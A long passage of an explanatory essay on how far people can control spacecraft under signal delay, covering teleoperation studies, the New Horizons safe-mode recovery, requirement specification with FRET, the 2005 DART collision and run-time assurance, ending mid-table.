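Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether people would do the same with an arm that copied the movements of the human arm and hand. Three students who had never used such a device each practised for four and a half hours. Watching through a television camera, they then stacked wooden blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg. In half of the 360 trials, Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running videotape from a recording machine to a playback machine.

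All three students moved and waited without anyone telling them to. They used large, quick movements to carry an object across the table, and then many small ones to line it up, so the delay did most harm to the parts of the task that needed precision. Their hands also tended to drift while they waited, and even breathing could move the arm noticeably. Black confirmed Ferrell's finding that completion time rises in proportion to the number of waits. Roughly,

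completion time ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

If a task takes 20 seconds without a delay and needs six waits, a delay of 3.5 seconds stretches it to 41 seconds. If the same task on Mars still needed six waits, it would take a little over 36 minutes when the planet is nearest and almost four and a half hours when it is farthest. This would be tedious but possible if the object stayed where it was. Black's blocks and pegs didn't move by themselves, but a tumbling satellite would have moved by the time each of the operator's commands reached it.

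Three subjects is a very small sample, although the pattern appeared in everyone Black tested, including those in preliminary trials. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) describes an experiment to find the point at which delay begins to matter. Participants drove a mobile robot under six levels of delay. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly and less accurately, and both effects first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. They apparently slowed down deliberately to keep the robot steady.

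A signal takes 240 milliseconds to travel to geostationary orbit and back. The round trip to a satellite in low orbit takes roughly twice as long if the signal goes through a geostationary relay. With a 240-millisecond delay, a controller on the ground has plenty of time to approve or stop a manoeuvre, but may already find it harder to steer one smoothly by hand. How much control a delay leaves depends partly on how often the person has to act, because approval at a hold point needs one round trip and steering needs one for every correction.

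Researchers at MIT soon began to study supervisory control, which needs fewer round trips. A person gives the machine a short-term goal, such as grasping a block, and a computer near the machine works out the movements. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, found that it had advantages when direct control was difficult. The person still decides what to do but leaves the method to the computer. Similarly, a rover can choose its own route to a rock that a scientist has picked.

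### Crews and a distant mission control

*H* is fixed in the time budget, but delay may also affect how well people decide. Most of the evidence comes from studies of astronauts, or volunteers playing astronauts, who worked with mission control over a delayed link. It applies only partly to uncrewed spacecraft, since a crew can act for itself while it waits. But in both cases, people on the ground must advise on a situation that may have changed since they last heard about it.

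In *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, Mavrakis, Law and Shum summarise a study on the International Space Station with communication delays of 50 seconds. The crew's performance and mood worsened, and their stress rose. Suggested remedies included giving the crew more autonomy and reducing back-and-forth messages, and astronauts asked for text or video messages. Mavrakis and colleagues also cite ground simulations in which delay increased mission control's workload and stress and led to failed tasks. Crews in these simulations did not always acknowledge commands, and a long delay makes it difficult to tell whether a silent crew is still going to reply.

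A longer delay can be less stressful than a shorter one. *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions* describes a field simulation in which a support team advised explorers on where to take samples. Signals took 5 minutes each way in some sessions and 15 in others. With the shorter delay, the team had ten more minutes before each deadline, but their decisions were generally more "frantic". They apparently felt closer to the explorers and tried harder to influence them directly. The longer delay gave them less chance to do this. The researchers planned each search to last 30 minutes, about as long as a round trip at the longer delay, so the team could still contribute before the next phase began.

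That result comes from one simulation, and the researchers found it counterintuitive. But if it is right, planners can't assume that every extra minute will improve the decision. It may help more to fix in advance which decisions the ground team will make, and to schedule the work around those decisions.

Results at lunar delays have only recently begun to appear. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to learn stitching from a remote instructor, either almost in real time or with a 4-second delay. The delayed group took longer to complete five stitches, though the difference had shrunk by the fifth. Their stitches were just as good, but the instructors reported a higher mental workload. This is encouraging for a simple task that the learner can pause at any moment, but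 it doesn't show that a controller could talk someone through a fuel leak.

Parisi and colleagues show how little research there is. They began with 117 papers on communication delay and kept the 22 that reported experiments in which two groups or individuals had to work together. These gave 32 separate results:

- 28 were at delays typical of Mars missions, from 30 seconds to 22 minutes one way.
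- Three were at delays of less than two seconds, as in low orbit.
- One was at a lunar delay, of five seconds.

The only result for lunar-range delays came from air traffic controllers talking to people who played the pilots of unmanned aircraft. The controllers, who were not trained for spaceflight or doing spaceflight tasks, found a five-second delay less acceptable than a one-second delay. The team also surveyed 92 simulated space missions and found only one, Mars-500, with any delay in the lunar range. Its delay varied between 8 and 736 seconds, and nobody has published specific findings for the short delays.

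There is more research on Mars delays, but it doesn't cover the hardest case, in which people solve problems together with a 22-minute delay. Four of the 22 papers studied joint problem-solving, all with a delay of five minutes each way. At the greater distance, NASA expects the crew to solve urgent problems that mission control now handles almost entirely, with more than 80 people supporting the space station during the day.

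The samples are also often small. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, for example, describes two isolation experiments, lasting 17 and 120 days, with six volunteers each. This is understandable because long simulations are expensive, but one unusually calm or quarrelsome crew could change the result.

The NASA review also excluded studies of people controlling robots from a distance, because its subject was cooperation between crews and the ground. So it can't show how much is known about controlling uncrewed spacecraft. The MIT experiments and the 2025 driving study are more relevant to that question, but none of them tested a flight team that sees a problem once and sends one reply hours later. The best evidence about that situation comes from real missions.

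### New Horizons at Pluto

When NASA's New Horizons probe flew past Pluto on 14 July 2015, a signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth. Nobody could steer the probe during the flyby, but the team made important decisions until shortly before it.

One decision was whether to use a safer plan. After astronomers discovered two more small moons of Pluto, the team worried that dust in the system might destroy the probe. Bowman (2023), who managed the mission's operations, describes in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* how they prepared an alternative command sequence. It would have turned the dish antenna forwards as a shield for the four most dangerous hours, but the probe would have missed some observations. The team studied the probe's pictures of the way ahead, and on 2 July they found no hazards and chose the normal sequence.

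The team could also shift the whole sequence by up to 450 seconds if the probe was on course to arrive early or late. New navigation pictures came in daily, and about 12 hours passed between receiving a set and the first chance to send a correction. The final pictures suggested a change, but the error was within the allowed margin, so the team did not change the timing. The probe arrived 88 seconds early and still met its targets.

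At 1:54 p.m. Eastern time on 4 July, the team lost contact with New Horizons. NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly* reports that the onboard autopilot had switched to the backup computer, put the probe in safe mode and commanded the backup to contact Earth. The signal returned less than an hour and a half later.

The team had caused the problem by scheduling the main computer to store the nine-day flyby sequence while it was compressing old pictures, and it couldn't do both. NASA called this a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the commands and found no fault in the hardware or software. The probe had protected itself, but it couldn't return to its schedule on its own. According to *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, the restart had erased the flyby files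 from the main computer, including supporting files that the team had been sending since December.

The flyby sequence had to begin around midday on 7 July. The review board met at 4 p.m. on the 4th, so the team had about 68 hours. A signal took 8 hours 49 minutes to make the round trip, so seven round trips would have fitted. But engineers also had to write each set of commands, test it on a simulator and have it checked, which left time for only four. Bowman's team planned to use three and keep one in reserve. Stern and Grinspoon remember there being time for only three.

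Bowman then asked Stern whether her team should also try to rescue the observations planned for the next three days. No onboard software could have made that decision for him. He told her to give up the observations and concentrate on the flyby.

The team sent the first commands in the early hours of 5 July, more than 12 hours after the probe's signal had returned. The team therefore took longer to respond than the radio signals took to make the round trip. These commands restored normal communications, which were about a hundred times faster than the emergency link. The next set switched the probe back to its main computer, a step nobody had tried in flight before. The last set restored the flyby sequence and its files. The engineers used two simulators at once, and Stern and Grinspoon think the recovery would have taken days longer with only one.

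The sequence started on time. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, none of them essential to its main goals. One loss that did matter to the scientists was a final search for small moons, which would have been several times more sensitive than the previous one.

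The team kept control of the mission despite a nine-hour round-trip signal delay because the probe was safe while it waited for instructions. It was coasting through empty space with a working radio and enough power. But if the same fault had occurred on 14 July, the probe would have been far past Pluto by the time a reply arrived.

The team had estimated that they would need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault. Most of the essential observations began three days before the closest approach, so they set the flyby sequence to start seven days before it. From then on the probe would be in "encounter mode", and after a fault it would restart and return to its sequence in about seven minutes without waiting for instructions from Earth. The planners scheduled each essential observation twice, more than seven minutes apart, so that one restart could not ruin both.

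Before 7 July, a fault would make the probe stop and signal Earth for help. After that date, the same fault would make it continue without help. People chose the date of this change based on how quickly they estimated they could respond and how long signals took to travel. They also rehearsed the sequence twice in flight, in 2012 and 2013. The fault on 4 July was the last before Pluto to put the probe in safe mode, so the flyby never tested whether encounter mode would have rescued it.

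## Whether human intentions can be specified before flight

Well before the Pluto flyby, the New Horizons team decided what the probe should do after a fault, because commands from Earth would have arrived too late. Deciding in advance works only if people can write instructions that make the software do what they intend.

For most of the space age, people have not had to get everything right before launch. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for more adaptable spacecraft, describes three stages. Engineers hardwired the behaviour of the earliest spacecraft and could not change it after launch. Onboard computers then made it possible to send new commands, so spacecraft became less autonomous, and people on the ground diagnosed most problems and made most decisions. Many missions survived surprises this way. In the third stage, which is still largely a proposal, spacecraft would make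 their own decisions based on what they observed. Designers would have to specify before launch what they wanted in situations they could not yet describe.

### One task in four forms

Suppose a team wants an orbiter to photograph a crater on the Moon without draining its battery. They could write timed commands, much like a list that Baker and Phillips give as an example:

- 14:00:00: turn the camera towards the crater
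- 14:04:30: switch on the camera
- 14:05:00: take 20 pictures
- 14:05:40: switch off the camera
- 14:06:00: turn the solar panels towards the Sun

The list includes nothing about the battery because an engineer calculated last week that it would be 60 per cent charged at 14:00 and that the pictures would use 5 per cent. If a solar panel has jammed since then and the charge is down to 20 per cent, the orbiter will take the pictures anyway. With timed commands, the orbiter can't choose its actions, so the commands depend heavily on the team's forecast.

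The team can at least guard against errors in timing. Under ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard that European space agencies and companies developed together, a spacecraft can release a stored command at a set position instead of a set time. An orbiter running a minute early in a low lunar orbit would be nearly 100 kilometres ahead of its planned position, but with a position-based command it would still photograph the right crater.

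The team could also write conditional rules:

- When the crater is in view and the battery is above 40 per cent, take 20 pictures.
- If the battery falls below 30 per cent, switch off the camera and turn the panels towards the Sun.

These rules deal with the jammed panel, but they cover only situations that the people who wrote them foresaw. Suppose the battery is at 39 per cent on the last pass before two weeks of lunar night. Taking the pictures would leave it at 34 per cent, which is safe, and any scientist on the team would want them, but the rules stop the orbiter from taking them. A faulty sensor might also report 29 per cent for an instant and end a session unnecessarily. ECSS therefore forbids fault-protection software from reacting to a single reading. It also requires a way to avoid or resolve conflicts between autonomous actions and scheduled commands.

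A goal for an onboard planner leaves more open:

- Take 20 sharp pictures of the crater by Friday.
- Never let the battery fall below 30 per cent.

The planner chooses the pass and the order of the steps, so it can use the pass at 39 per cent. NASA tried a related method on its small space telescope ASTERIA in 2018 and 2019. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), the telescope used a network of tasks instead of timed command sequences.

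The goal also permits methods that the team would have rejected. To save power, the planner might switch off a heater that protects another instrument, because nobody specified that the heater had to stay on. Better planning software doesn't solve this. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) notes in a review of spacecraft planning that onboard planners have worked from predefined goals, and that learning-based methods for calculating trajectories generally take the objectives and constraints as given.

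With a learned controller, people don't write the behaviour at all. They write a score, and training in a simulator adjusts the software to increase it:

score = number of sharp pictures − 50 × number of times the battery falls below 30 per cent

This scoring resembles the planner's goal, but it replaces "never" with a penalty that extra pictures can outweigh. If running the battery down once allows three extra passes of 20 pictures each, the controller gains 60 points and loses 50. The engineer could raise the penalty to 1,000. An extra pass, which earns 20 points, would then be worth taking whenever the chance of draining the battery was below 2 per cent, but nobody on the team chose 2 per cent as an acceptable risk. If the penalty is very large, the controller may learn to leave the camera off.

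The word "sharp" is also a problem. If the scoring software measures sharpness by contrast, the controller may learn to photograph the crater when the Sun is low and long shadows hide the crater floor, which the scientists wanted to see. Run-time assurance, in which an onboard monitor overrides the controller, can make the battery limit absolute again, but it won't stop the controller from choosing shadowed images.

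Giving the machine more freedom therefore changes what people have to foresee. Timed commands require them to predict the orbiter's condition when each command runs, while a goal or a score requires them to think of everything the team would mind losing. A timed list is also much easier to check, because the team can simulate it from start to finish, whereas a planner might produce thousands of different plans. For a satellite that repeats the same job in a predictable orbit, the list may well be the better choice. Goals become more attractive when conditions change faster than the team can write new lists.

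### What an autonomy level measures

The first three forms closely match the levels of autonomy in the European standard. At level E1, people control the mission mainly in real time. At E2 the craft carries out a schedule written on the ground, at E3 it reacts to events and runs onboard procedures, and at E4 it replans its own mission to reach a goal. The standard has no separate level for a learned controller.

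These levels have barely changed since ECSS (2008), but the 2025 edition dropped a separate scale for faults. At F1 on that scale, a spacecraft put itself in a safe state after a fault and left the rest to ground controllers, while at F2 it also resumed its mission. New Horizons in effect moved from F1 to F2 when its flyby sequence began. The old scale described that change better than E1 to E4 can, because the probe was following a timed sequence both before and after the change.

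The American scale has six levels. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, modelled it on the levels used for cars and aircraft.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters safe mode after a fault | Analyses everything and commands every other action |
| 1 | Also reports its own assessment of its condition and surroundings | Checks the assessment and commands the craft |
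| 2 | Also forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Decides whether to act on them |
| 3 | Deals with faults and risks itself, and proposes mission plans | Approves the mission plans |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans | Monitors regularly and helps to set the mission's parameters |
| 5 | Also develops the mission's parameters | Monitors occasionally |

This scale leaves open which decisions people keep, because "the ground" need not be a person. At Level 3, for instance, the ground must approve a mission plan before the craft carries it out. In their second paper, Baker and Phillips add a six-level scale for ground systems. At its top level, software analyses the telemetry and decides which commands to send, while people look in occasionally. A Level 0 satellite commanded by a Level 5 ground station would have almost no autonomy of its own, yet no person would be making its routine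 decisions.

The levels also include monitoring, but their definitions don't specify whether the people who monitor can stop anything. Level 5 is particularly unclear. By definition, a Level 5 spacecraft develops its own mission parameters, but elsewhere in the second paper ground controllers still supply mission directives and operating parameters, and the spacecraft chooses only the method. People who choose the mission keep a good deal of control, at least on the view that control means the spacecraft responds to human reasons, while people who only read occasional reports about a mission the spacecraft chose keep very little.

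Baker and Phillips acknowledge that their terms are loosely defined and offer little help to designers. They expect the levels to be useful mainly in marketing and in explaining spacecraft to lawmakers and the public. That is a reasonable aim, but a law banning spacecraft above Level 3 would still allow the satellite that no person commands.

ECSS sets out the powers that operators retain separately from its autonomy levels. At every level, people on the ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and in normal operation a function they have switched off must stay off until they restore it. They must also be able to change the values that autonomous functions use, such as battery limits, without rewriting software. The standard also covers periods when operators cannot reach the craft. A deep-space craft should typically be able to continue its normal work without contact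 for ten days plus the longest period it spends behind the Sun. Each mission can adapt these rules, so they are not guarantees, but they cover what a person could still change, which the levels do not. An E4 spacecraft that met all of them would leave its operators with more power than an E2 spacecraft that met none.

### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers also write requirements, which state what the finished spacecraft must do, however it works inside. The requirement "The camera shall switch off when the battery is low" doesn't specify how low, how soon, or whether the rule applies in every mode. NASA's Ames Research Center developed a free program called FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, to make engineers specify such details. The user writes each requirement in a restricted form of English with six fields, as Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues explain in *Formal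 Requirements Elicitation with FRET*.

| Field | What it settles | The camera rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In which mode the rule applies | In imaging mode |
| Condition | What brings it into force | when battery < 30 |
| Component | Which part must obey | the camera controller |
| Shall | That the rule is binding | shall |
| Timing | When the response must come | within 5 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy camera off |

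*Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people to dress, describes a newer, optional field for probability. An engineer could use it to require that the camera switch off in time in at least 99 per cent of cases.

The timing field shows why such a tool is useful. If the engineer leaves it blank, FRET assumes "eventually", so a camera that switched off an hour later, after the battery had gone flat, would satisfy the requirement.

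FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time. A simplified version of the formula would be:

G ((imaging and battery < 30) → F≤5 camera off)

G means "at every moment", and F≤5 means "at some moment within the next 5 seconds". Few engineers can read such formulas easily, so FRET also presents the requirement in ordinary English and in a diagram. In its simulator, the engineer can change the battery level over time and see when the requirement holds. She might try a case that the original sentence leaves unclear, such as a battery that is already at 25 per cent when imaging mode begins.

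FRET can also check requirements for conflicts by testing whether they are realisable, which means that some controller could satisfy all of them whatever its surroundings do. If a second requirement kept the camera on throughout every pass, no controller could obey both when the battery ran low halfway through. A check like this might have caught the conflict in the asteroid probe's advance directive, where one clause limited thruster use and another ordered a retreat.

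The engineer then links each term in the requirement to a signal in a model of the software. Other programs search the model for any sequence of inputs that would violate the requirement, whereas a conventional test tries only the cases that somebody chose. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how engineers can also turn FRET requirements into monitors that check a robot while it operates.

Experience with FRET is encouraging, but most of it comes from researchers who build or study such tools. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, used it in four case studies and found it suitable for working out requirements and tracing them to a specification. Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first, then learned quickly because their requirements followed recurring patterns. Researchers have since begun to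 collect such patterns in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025). *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) is more critical, reporting that engineers still have to translate their requirements by hand, work around things FRET's language cannot express, and learn several difficult programs.

A perfect translation of the requirement can't show that 30 per cent was the right battery limit. If the radio needs a third of the battery to send a distress signal, the software could pass every check and the orbiter could still be lost.

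### The 2005 DART collision

A wrong figure in a requirement contributed to the failure of DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), a NASA spacecraft built by Orbital Sciences Corporation. (NASA later gave the same name to an unrelated mission that struck an asteroid in 2022.) According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the rendezvous spacecraft was supposed to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it for most of a 24-hour mission, without help from the ground.

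Like the mission AstroForge now plans, DART had no means of receiving commands. DART's designers considered this "philosophically consistent" with a demonstration of autonomy.

DART launched on 15 April 2005 and reached an orbit about 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 kilometres below it. By then, controllers had noticed something odd in its navigation data. When DART began its final approach, they saw it using far more fuel than expected and realised the mission would probably end early, but they could not intervene.

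DART repeatedly lost track of its position. Its software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimate with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again with data from the main GPS receiver. But that receiver's velocity reading was always wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so each new estimate drifted away from the measurements until the software reset again, about once every three minutes. The thrusters kept firing to correct nonexistent errors.

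The receiver's error was a known bug, and the team had never installed the fix. Most of the team thought the software didn't use the velocity reading, because somebody had changed the reset procedure without properly documenting the change. The simulator also modeled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect, so ground tests never showed the problem.

The receiver met its requirement, which allowed an error of up to 2 metres a second, but the navigation software could not tolerate an error even a third that size.

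The software might still have recovered if the team had not changed its "gain", which sets how far each new measurement corrects the estimate. Suppose, as a simplification, that the position estimate drifts by 0.6 metres every second, and that each second's measurement removes a fraction *K* of the error. The error stops growing when

error = 0.6 ÷ *K* metres

If the gain *K* is 0.05, the error settles at 12 metres. If *K* is 0.005, the error grows towards 120 metres, so software that resets at 100 metres will reset repeatedly. These values are invented, but DART had this kind of fault. The team lowered the gain shortly before launch, after correcting a units error in a simulation, and schedule pressure led them to skip a proper test. Investigators found that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

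DART's main close-range sensor bounced lasers off MUBLCOM and could measure both direction and distance, but the software would not start using the distance until DART had flown through a waypoint, an imaginary sphere of radius 6.3 metres located 200 metres behind the satellite. DART then missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, its estimate of MUBLCOM's direction became increasingly accurate but its estimate of the distance was very poor, so it steered straight at the satellite.

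The collision-avoidance function switched on 1 minute 23 seconds before impact. If DART was already moving at its impact speed of 1.5 metres a second, it would have been about 125 metres away. But the function relied on the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of impact, the software calculated that DART was 130 metres from MUBLCOM and backing away at 0.3 metres a second.

Nobody on the ground knew that DART and MUBLCOM had collided. Almost four minutes later, DART's software wrongly calculated that its fuel was nearly gone, when about 30 per cent remained, and began the manoeuvres that ended the mission less than halfway through its planned 24 hours. MUBLCOM restarted itself and resumed operating in a slightly higher orbit. DART had cost $110 million and met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations.

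### What would have broken the chain

The investigators concluded that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the mishap. One can therefore ask, for each cause, what kind of human control would have been enough.

| Cause | Better specification | Better testing | An uplink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity error of 0.6 m/s | Yes, if the receiver's permitted error had matched what the software could handle | Yes, if the simulated receiver had made the same error | Probably, because controllers had over two hours' warning |
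| Late change of gain | Only through a rule that every late change must be tested again | Yes | Possibly, if controllers had found the cause and could change the gain in flight |
| Missed waypoint | Yes, for example by using the sensor's distance reading anywhere within 200 m | Yes, with realistic navigation errors | Probably not, because 200 m takes only 2 min 13 s at 1.5 m/s |
| Collision avoidance that used the same faulty data | Yes, by requiring a separate sensor | Yes, if testers had given it a false position | No, because controllers didn't know the true distance either |

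Testing does best in this table, but only in hindsight, because testers would have had to know that the software used the velocity reading, and most of the team believed it didn't. The investigators also found that engineers had studied the effects of a navigation component failing completely, but not of one that kept working badly.

A formal check might have done better here. An engineer could have specified that, for any velocity error of up to 2 metres a second, the estimate must settle within ten minutes. A program could then have checked every error in that range, even though the simulated receiver was perfect and produced none. This assumes that the navigation mathematics was simple enough for such a program, which it may not have been.

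An uplink to DART would have been most useful early and almost worthless in the last few minutes. Early on, controllers could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the fault, and a simple command to stay 40 kilometres away would have prevented the collision, provided that DART had a contact window to receive it. The collision therefore supports live control on this mission, but it doesn't show that an abort command can make up for bad navigation.

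DART also shows that an autonomy level reveals little about control, because people gave the spacecraft fairly little freedom but kept no power to correct it. According to NASA, its software was mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands, adapted from the Pegasus rocket, which suited a launch but could not adjust to unexpected inputs in orbit. On the European scale, DART would have been around E2, with a few functions at E3.

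Everyone involved wanted DART to avoid hitting MUBLCOM, and that intention was presumably easy to write down. But NASA found that the collision-avoidance requirements were loose enough to permit several designs, some of which would not work. The investigation board wanted the government to control detailed specifications on future missions of this kind. NASA headquarters disagreed and thought the looser type of contract was acceptable with proper expert review and management. Headquarters had a point, because people who overlooked the same things might have repeated the figure of 2 metres a second in a longer specification.

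Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told SpaceNews (2006) that the outcome could have been different if the designers had listened to the experts they were paying. Export rules had also made it hard for Orbital Sciences to talk freely with the British company that supplied the GPS receiver. Croomes nevertheless said that the mission "almost worked", which is a fair description because the spacecraft missed its waypoint by less than two metres.

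### The asteroid DART and other successes

The other DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, shows that people can specify a difficult task in advance. On 26 September 2022 it deliberately struck Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres wide that orbits the asteroid Didymos, at about 6 kilometres a second. Its own software steered it for roughly the last four hours. No telescope had shown what Dimorphos looked like up close, and the spacecraft could distinguish it from Didymos only in about the last hour. The impact shortened the moon's orbital period by about half an hour.

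This was a harder navigation problem than the one in 2005, but in some ways the intention was easier to specify. The team wanted one measurable result, and no other goal competed with it. The spacecraft was meant to collide with another object, so it didn't need to save fuel for later, protect itself or keep a safe distance from anything.

The team also had protections that the 2005 mission lacked. They rehearsed the targeting software in flight, using the spacecraft's own pictures of Jupiter and its moon Europa, before it had to find Dimorphos. They could also send commands from Earth, about 11 million kilometres away, which would have arrived in less than 40 seconds, so they had some chance to intervene for most of those four hours. The mission is therefore good evidence for careful specification and testing, but weaker evidence that a spacecraft can do without commands.

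The same is true of most other successes. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* mentions the Mars rovers, which have relied heavily on autonomy for landing and scientific work, and Artemis I, which in 2022 tested an optical navigation system meant as a backup if contact with Earth failed. Nobody could have guided a Mars landing from Earth, so the landings show that people can specify a short, well-studied manoeuvre in advance. But flight teams could send corrections before and after the manoeuvre, and it is hard to know how many of these missions would have failed without those corrections.

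### Intentions that nobody has formed yet

Better requirements and tests help only when people already know what they want. Suppose the lunar orbiter is about to photograph its crater when gas starts to escape from a crack nearby. The scientists would probably want it to point the camera at the gas, but they never considered the possibility, so they had no intention to write down. They might also disagree, for example if one of them had waited three years for pictures of the crater.

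The team could add a general instruction, such as "photograph anything that changes quickly". The orbiter would then photograph the gas, but it would also photograph moving shadows and might fill its memory with them. The team could instead give the planner a number for how much new discoveries are worth compared with planned pictures. But they would have to choose the number before seeing any discoveries, and they might regret their choice afterwards.

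After the fault on New Horizons, Stern had to decide whether to give up three days of observations. He could make that choice because he knew by then what had gone wrong and how much time was left. People can make such decisions during flight if the spacecraft can safely wait. Otherwise, it has to follow a default that people chose without knowing the specific situation.

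## Whether limits can be enforced on board with nobody watching

A limit that people set before launch gives them control only if the spacecraft stays within it when nobody is watching. Engineers have two main ways to enforce limits on board. Fault protection responds when a measurement crosses a limit. Run-time assurance acts earlier, when the next command would lead the spacecraft to cross one.

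### Fault protection

Fault protection is the onboard software, sometimes with dedicated circuits, that detects a problem and responds without waiting for instructions from Earth. A monitor repeatedly compares a measurement, such as a temperature or a voltage, with a limit. If the measurement stays past the limit long enough, the monitor triggers a response, a short list of commands that engineers wrote and tested beforehand.

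A spacecraft usually tries mild responses before severe ones. Suppose a heater sticks on and a fuel tank gets too warm. The first response switches the heater off. If the tank keeps warming, the next one cuts power to the whole heater circuit and turns on a spare. If that fails, the spacecraft enters safe mode, which comes last because it stops the mission.

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite, has fault protection of this kind. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team protected it during experiments with new steering software. They first listed the ways an experiment could endanger the satellite. The main danger was a fast spin, which could bend its flexible antennas, interrupt its radio link and reduce its solar power. They set a limit of 20 degrees a second around each axis, enforced by a monitor that runs separately from the steering software.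 If the satellite exceeds the limit, the monitor disables the steering software and the satellite drifts. After a set time, the satellite also switches off its reaction wheels, the motor-driven wheels that turn it. An operator then has to reset the system before the next experiment.

The team could choose a passive response because drifting is safe for InnoCube. It has solar panels on all four long sides, so it gains more energy than it uses even while tumbling. The same response would be dangerous for a craft approaching another satellite, because it would keep moving after its thrusters stopped firing. This kind of fault protection also acts only after the satellite has broken the limit. InnoCube can probably survive a moment at 21 degrees a second, but a craft that has come too close to another satellite may be unable to stop.

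### Run-time assurance

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes safe mode as a "rudimentary" form of run-time assurance. A more advanced form already protects fighter pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive but could only call him on the radio, telling him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

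Run-time assurance works in three steps, which the onboard computer repeats throughout the flight:

1. The main controller proposes a command. The controller can be a person, ordinary software or a neural network.
2. A monitor uses a model of the craft's motion to predict where the command would lead.
3. If the craft would stay within its limits, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the system replaces or adjusts it.

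In the simplest design, the monitor switches to a backup controller that does one thing reliably, such as braking at full thrust. Some versions keep the backup running until the craft meets a set condition, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth between controllers. Another design uses a filter that replaces each unsafe command with the closest safe one. If the controller commands slightly too much speed, the filter reduces it and the mission continues.

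The monitor doesn't need to represent how the main controller works, so engineers can verify a simple monitor and backup thoroughly, and later replace the controller without repeating that work. This is a big advantage with learned controllers, which are often too complex to check completely. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller. A badly trained one would keep triggering the backup, and the craft might stay safe without ever finishing its task.

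### When a craft has to brake

A craft can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the craft can still stop.

Suppose a craft is closing on a satellite at 1.5 metres a second and can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

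*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 1.5² ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 112.5 metres

To stay out of a keep-out zone extending 20 metres from the satellite, the spacecraft must start braking at 132.5 metres. At 131 metres it is still far outside the zone but can no longer avoid entering it.

Engineers turn this into a single number, *h*, which is zero or more as long as the craft is safe. One version, adapted from Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, is

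*h* = √(2*a*(*d* − 20)) − *v*

where *d* is the distance to the satellite and *v* is the closing speed. The square root is the highest speed from which the craft could still stop in time, so *h* is the speed it has to spare. At 200 metres the highest safe speed is about 1.9 metres a second, which leaves 0.4 to spare. At 132.5 metres there is nothing to spare.

The monitor then has to keep *h* from falling below zero. *Safety Guaranteed Control for Spacecraft Inspection Mission* (2023) gives the usual mathematical rule, the barrier condition. Put simply:

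*h*(*x*) ≥ 0 in safe states, and the rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here *x* is the craft's state, meaning its position and velocity, and α is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. When *h* is large, the condition allows *h* to fall quickly, which gives the controller a lot of freedom. As *h* approaches zero, it can fall only slowly, and at zero it cannot fall at all. A craft that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one as long as it satisfies the condition, which requires strong enough thrusters.

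If engineers choose α(*h*) = 0.1*h*, the craft may coast at 1.5 metres a second until it is about 147 metres away, where a filter would start to brake gently. A simple switch would not brake until 132.5 metres, and then at full thrust. Engineers can adjust α to make the filter brake earlier and more gently, or later and harder.

In practice, even the switch has to act a little early, because the craft moves between checks. A monitor that checks once a second might find the craft safe at 133 metres, but by the next check it could be at 131.5 metres, when it is too late to switch.

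### Errors in what the monitor measures

These guarantees hold only if the monitor's position data are accurate. Suppose the distance estimate is 10 metres too long. The craft starts braking at a measured distance of 132.5 metres, but the true distance is 122.5, so it stops 10 metres from the satellite. That is well inside the keep-out zone, even though the computed value of *h* never fell below zero.

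The next table shows the effects of other errors if the craft starts braking at a measured 132.5 metres and stays at full thrust until it stops.

| Error | Where the craft stops |
|---|---|
| None | 20 m from the satellite |
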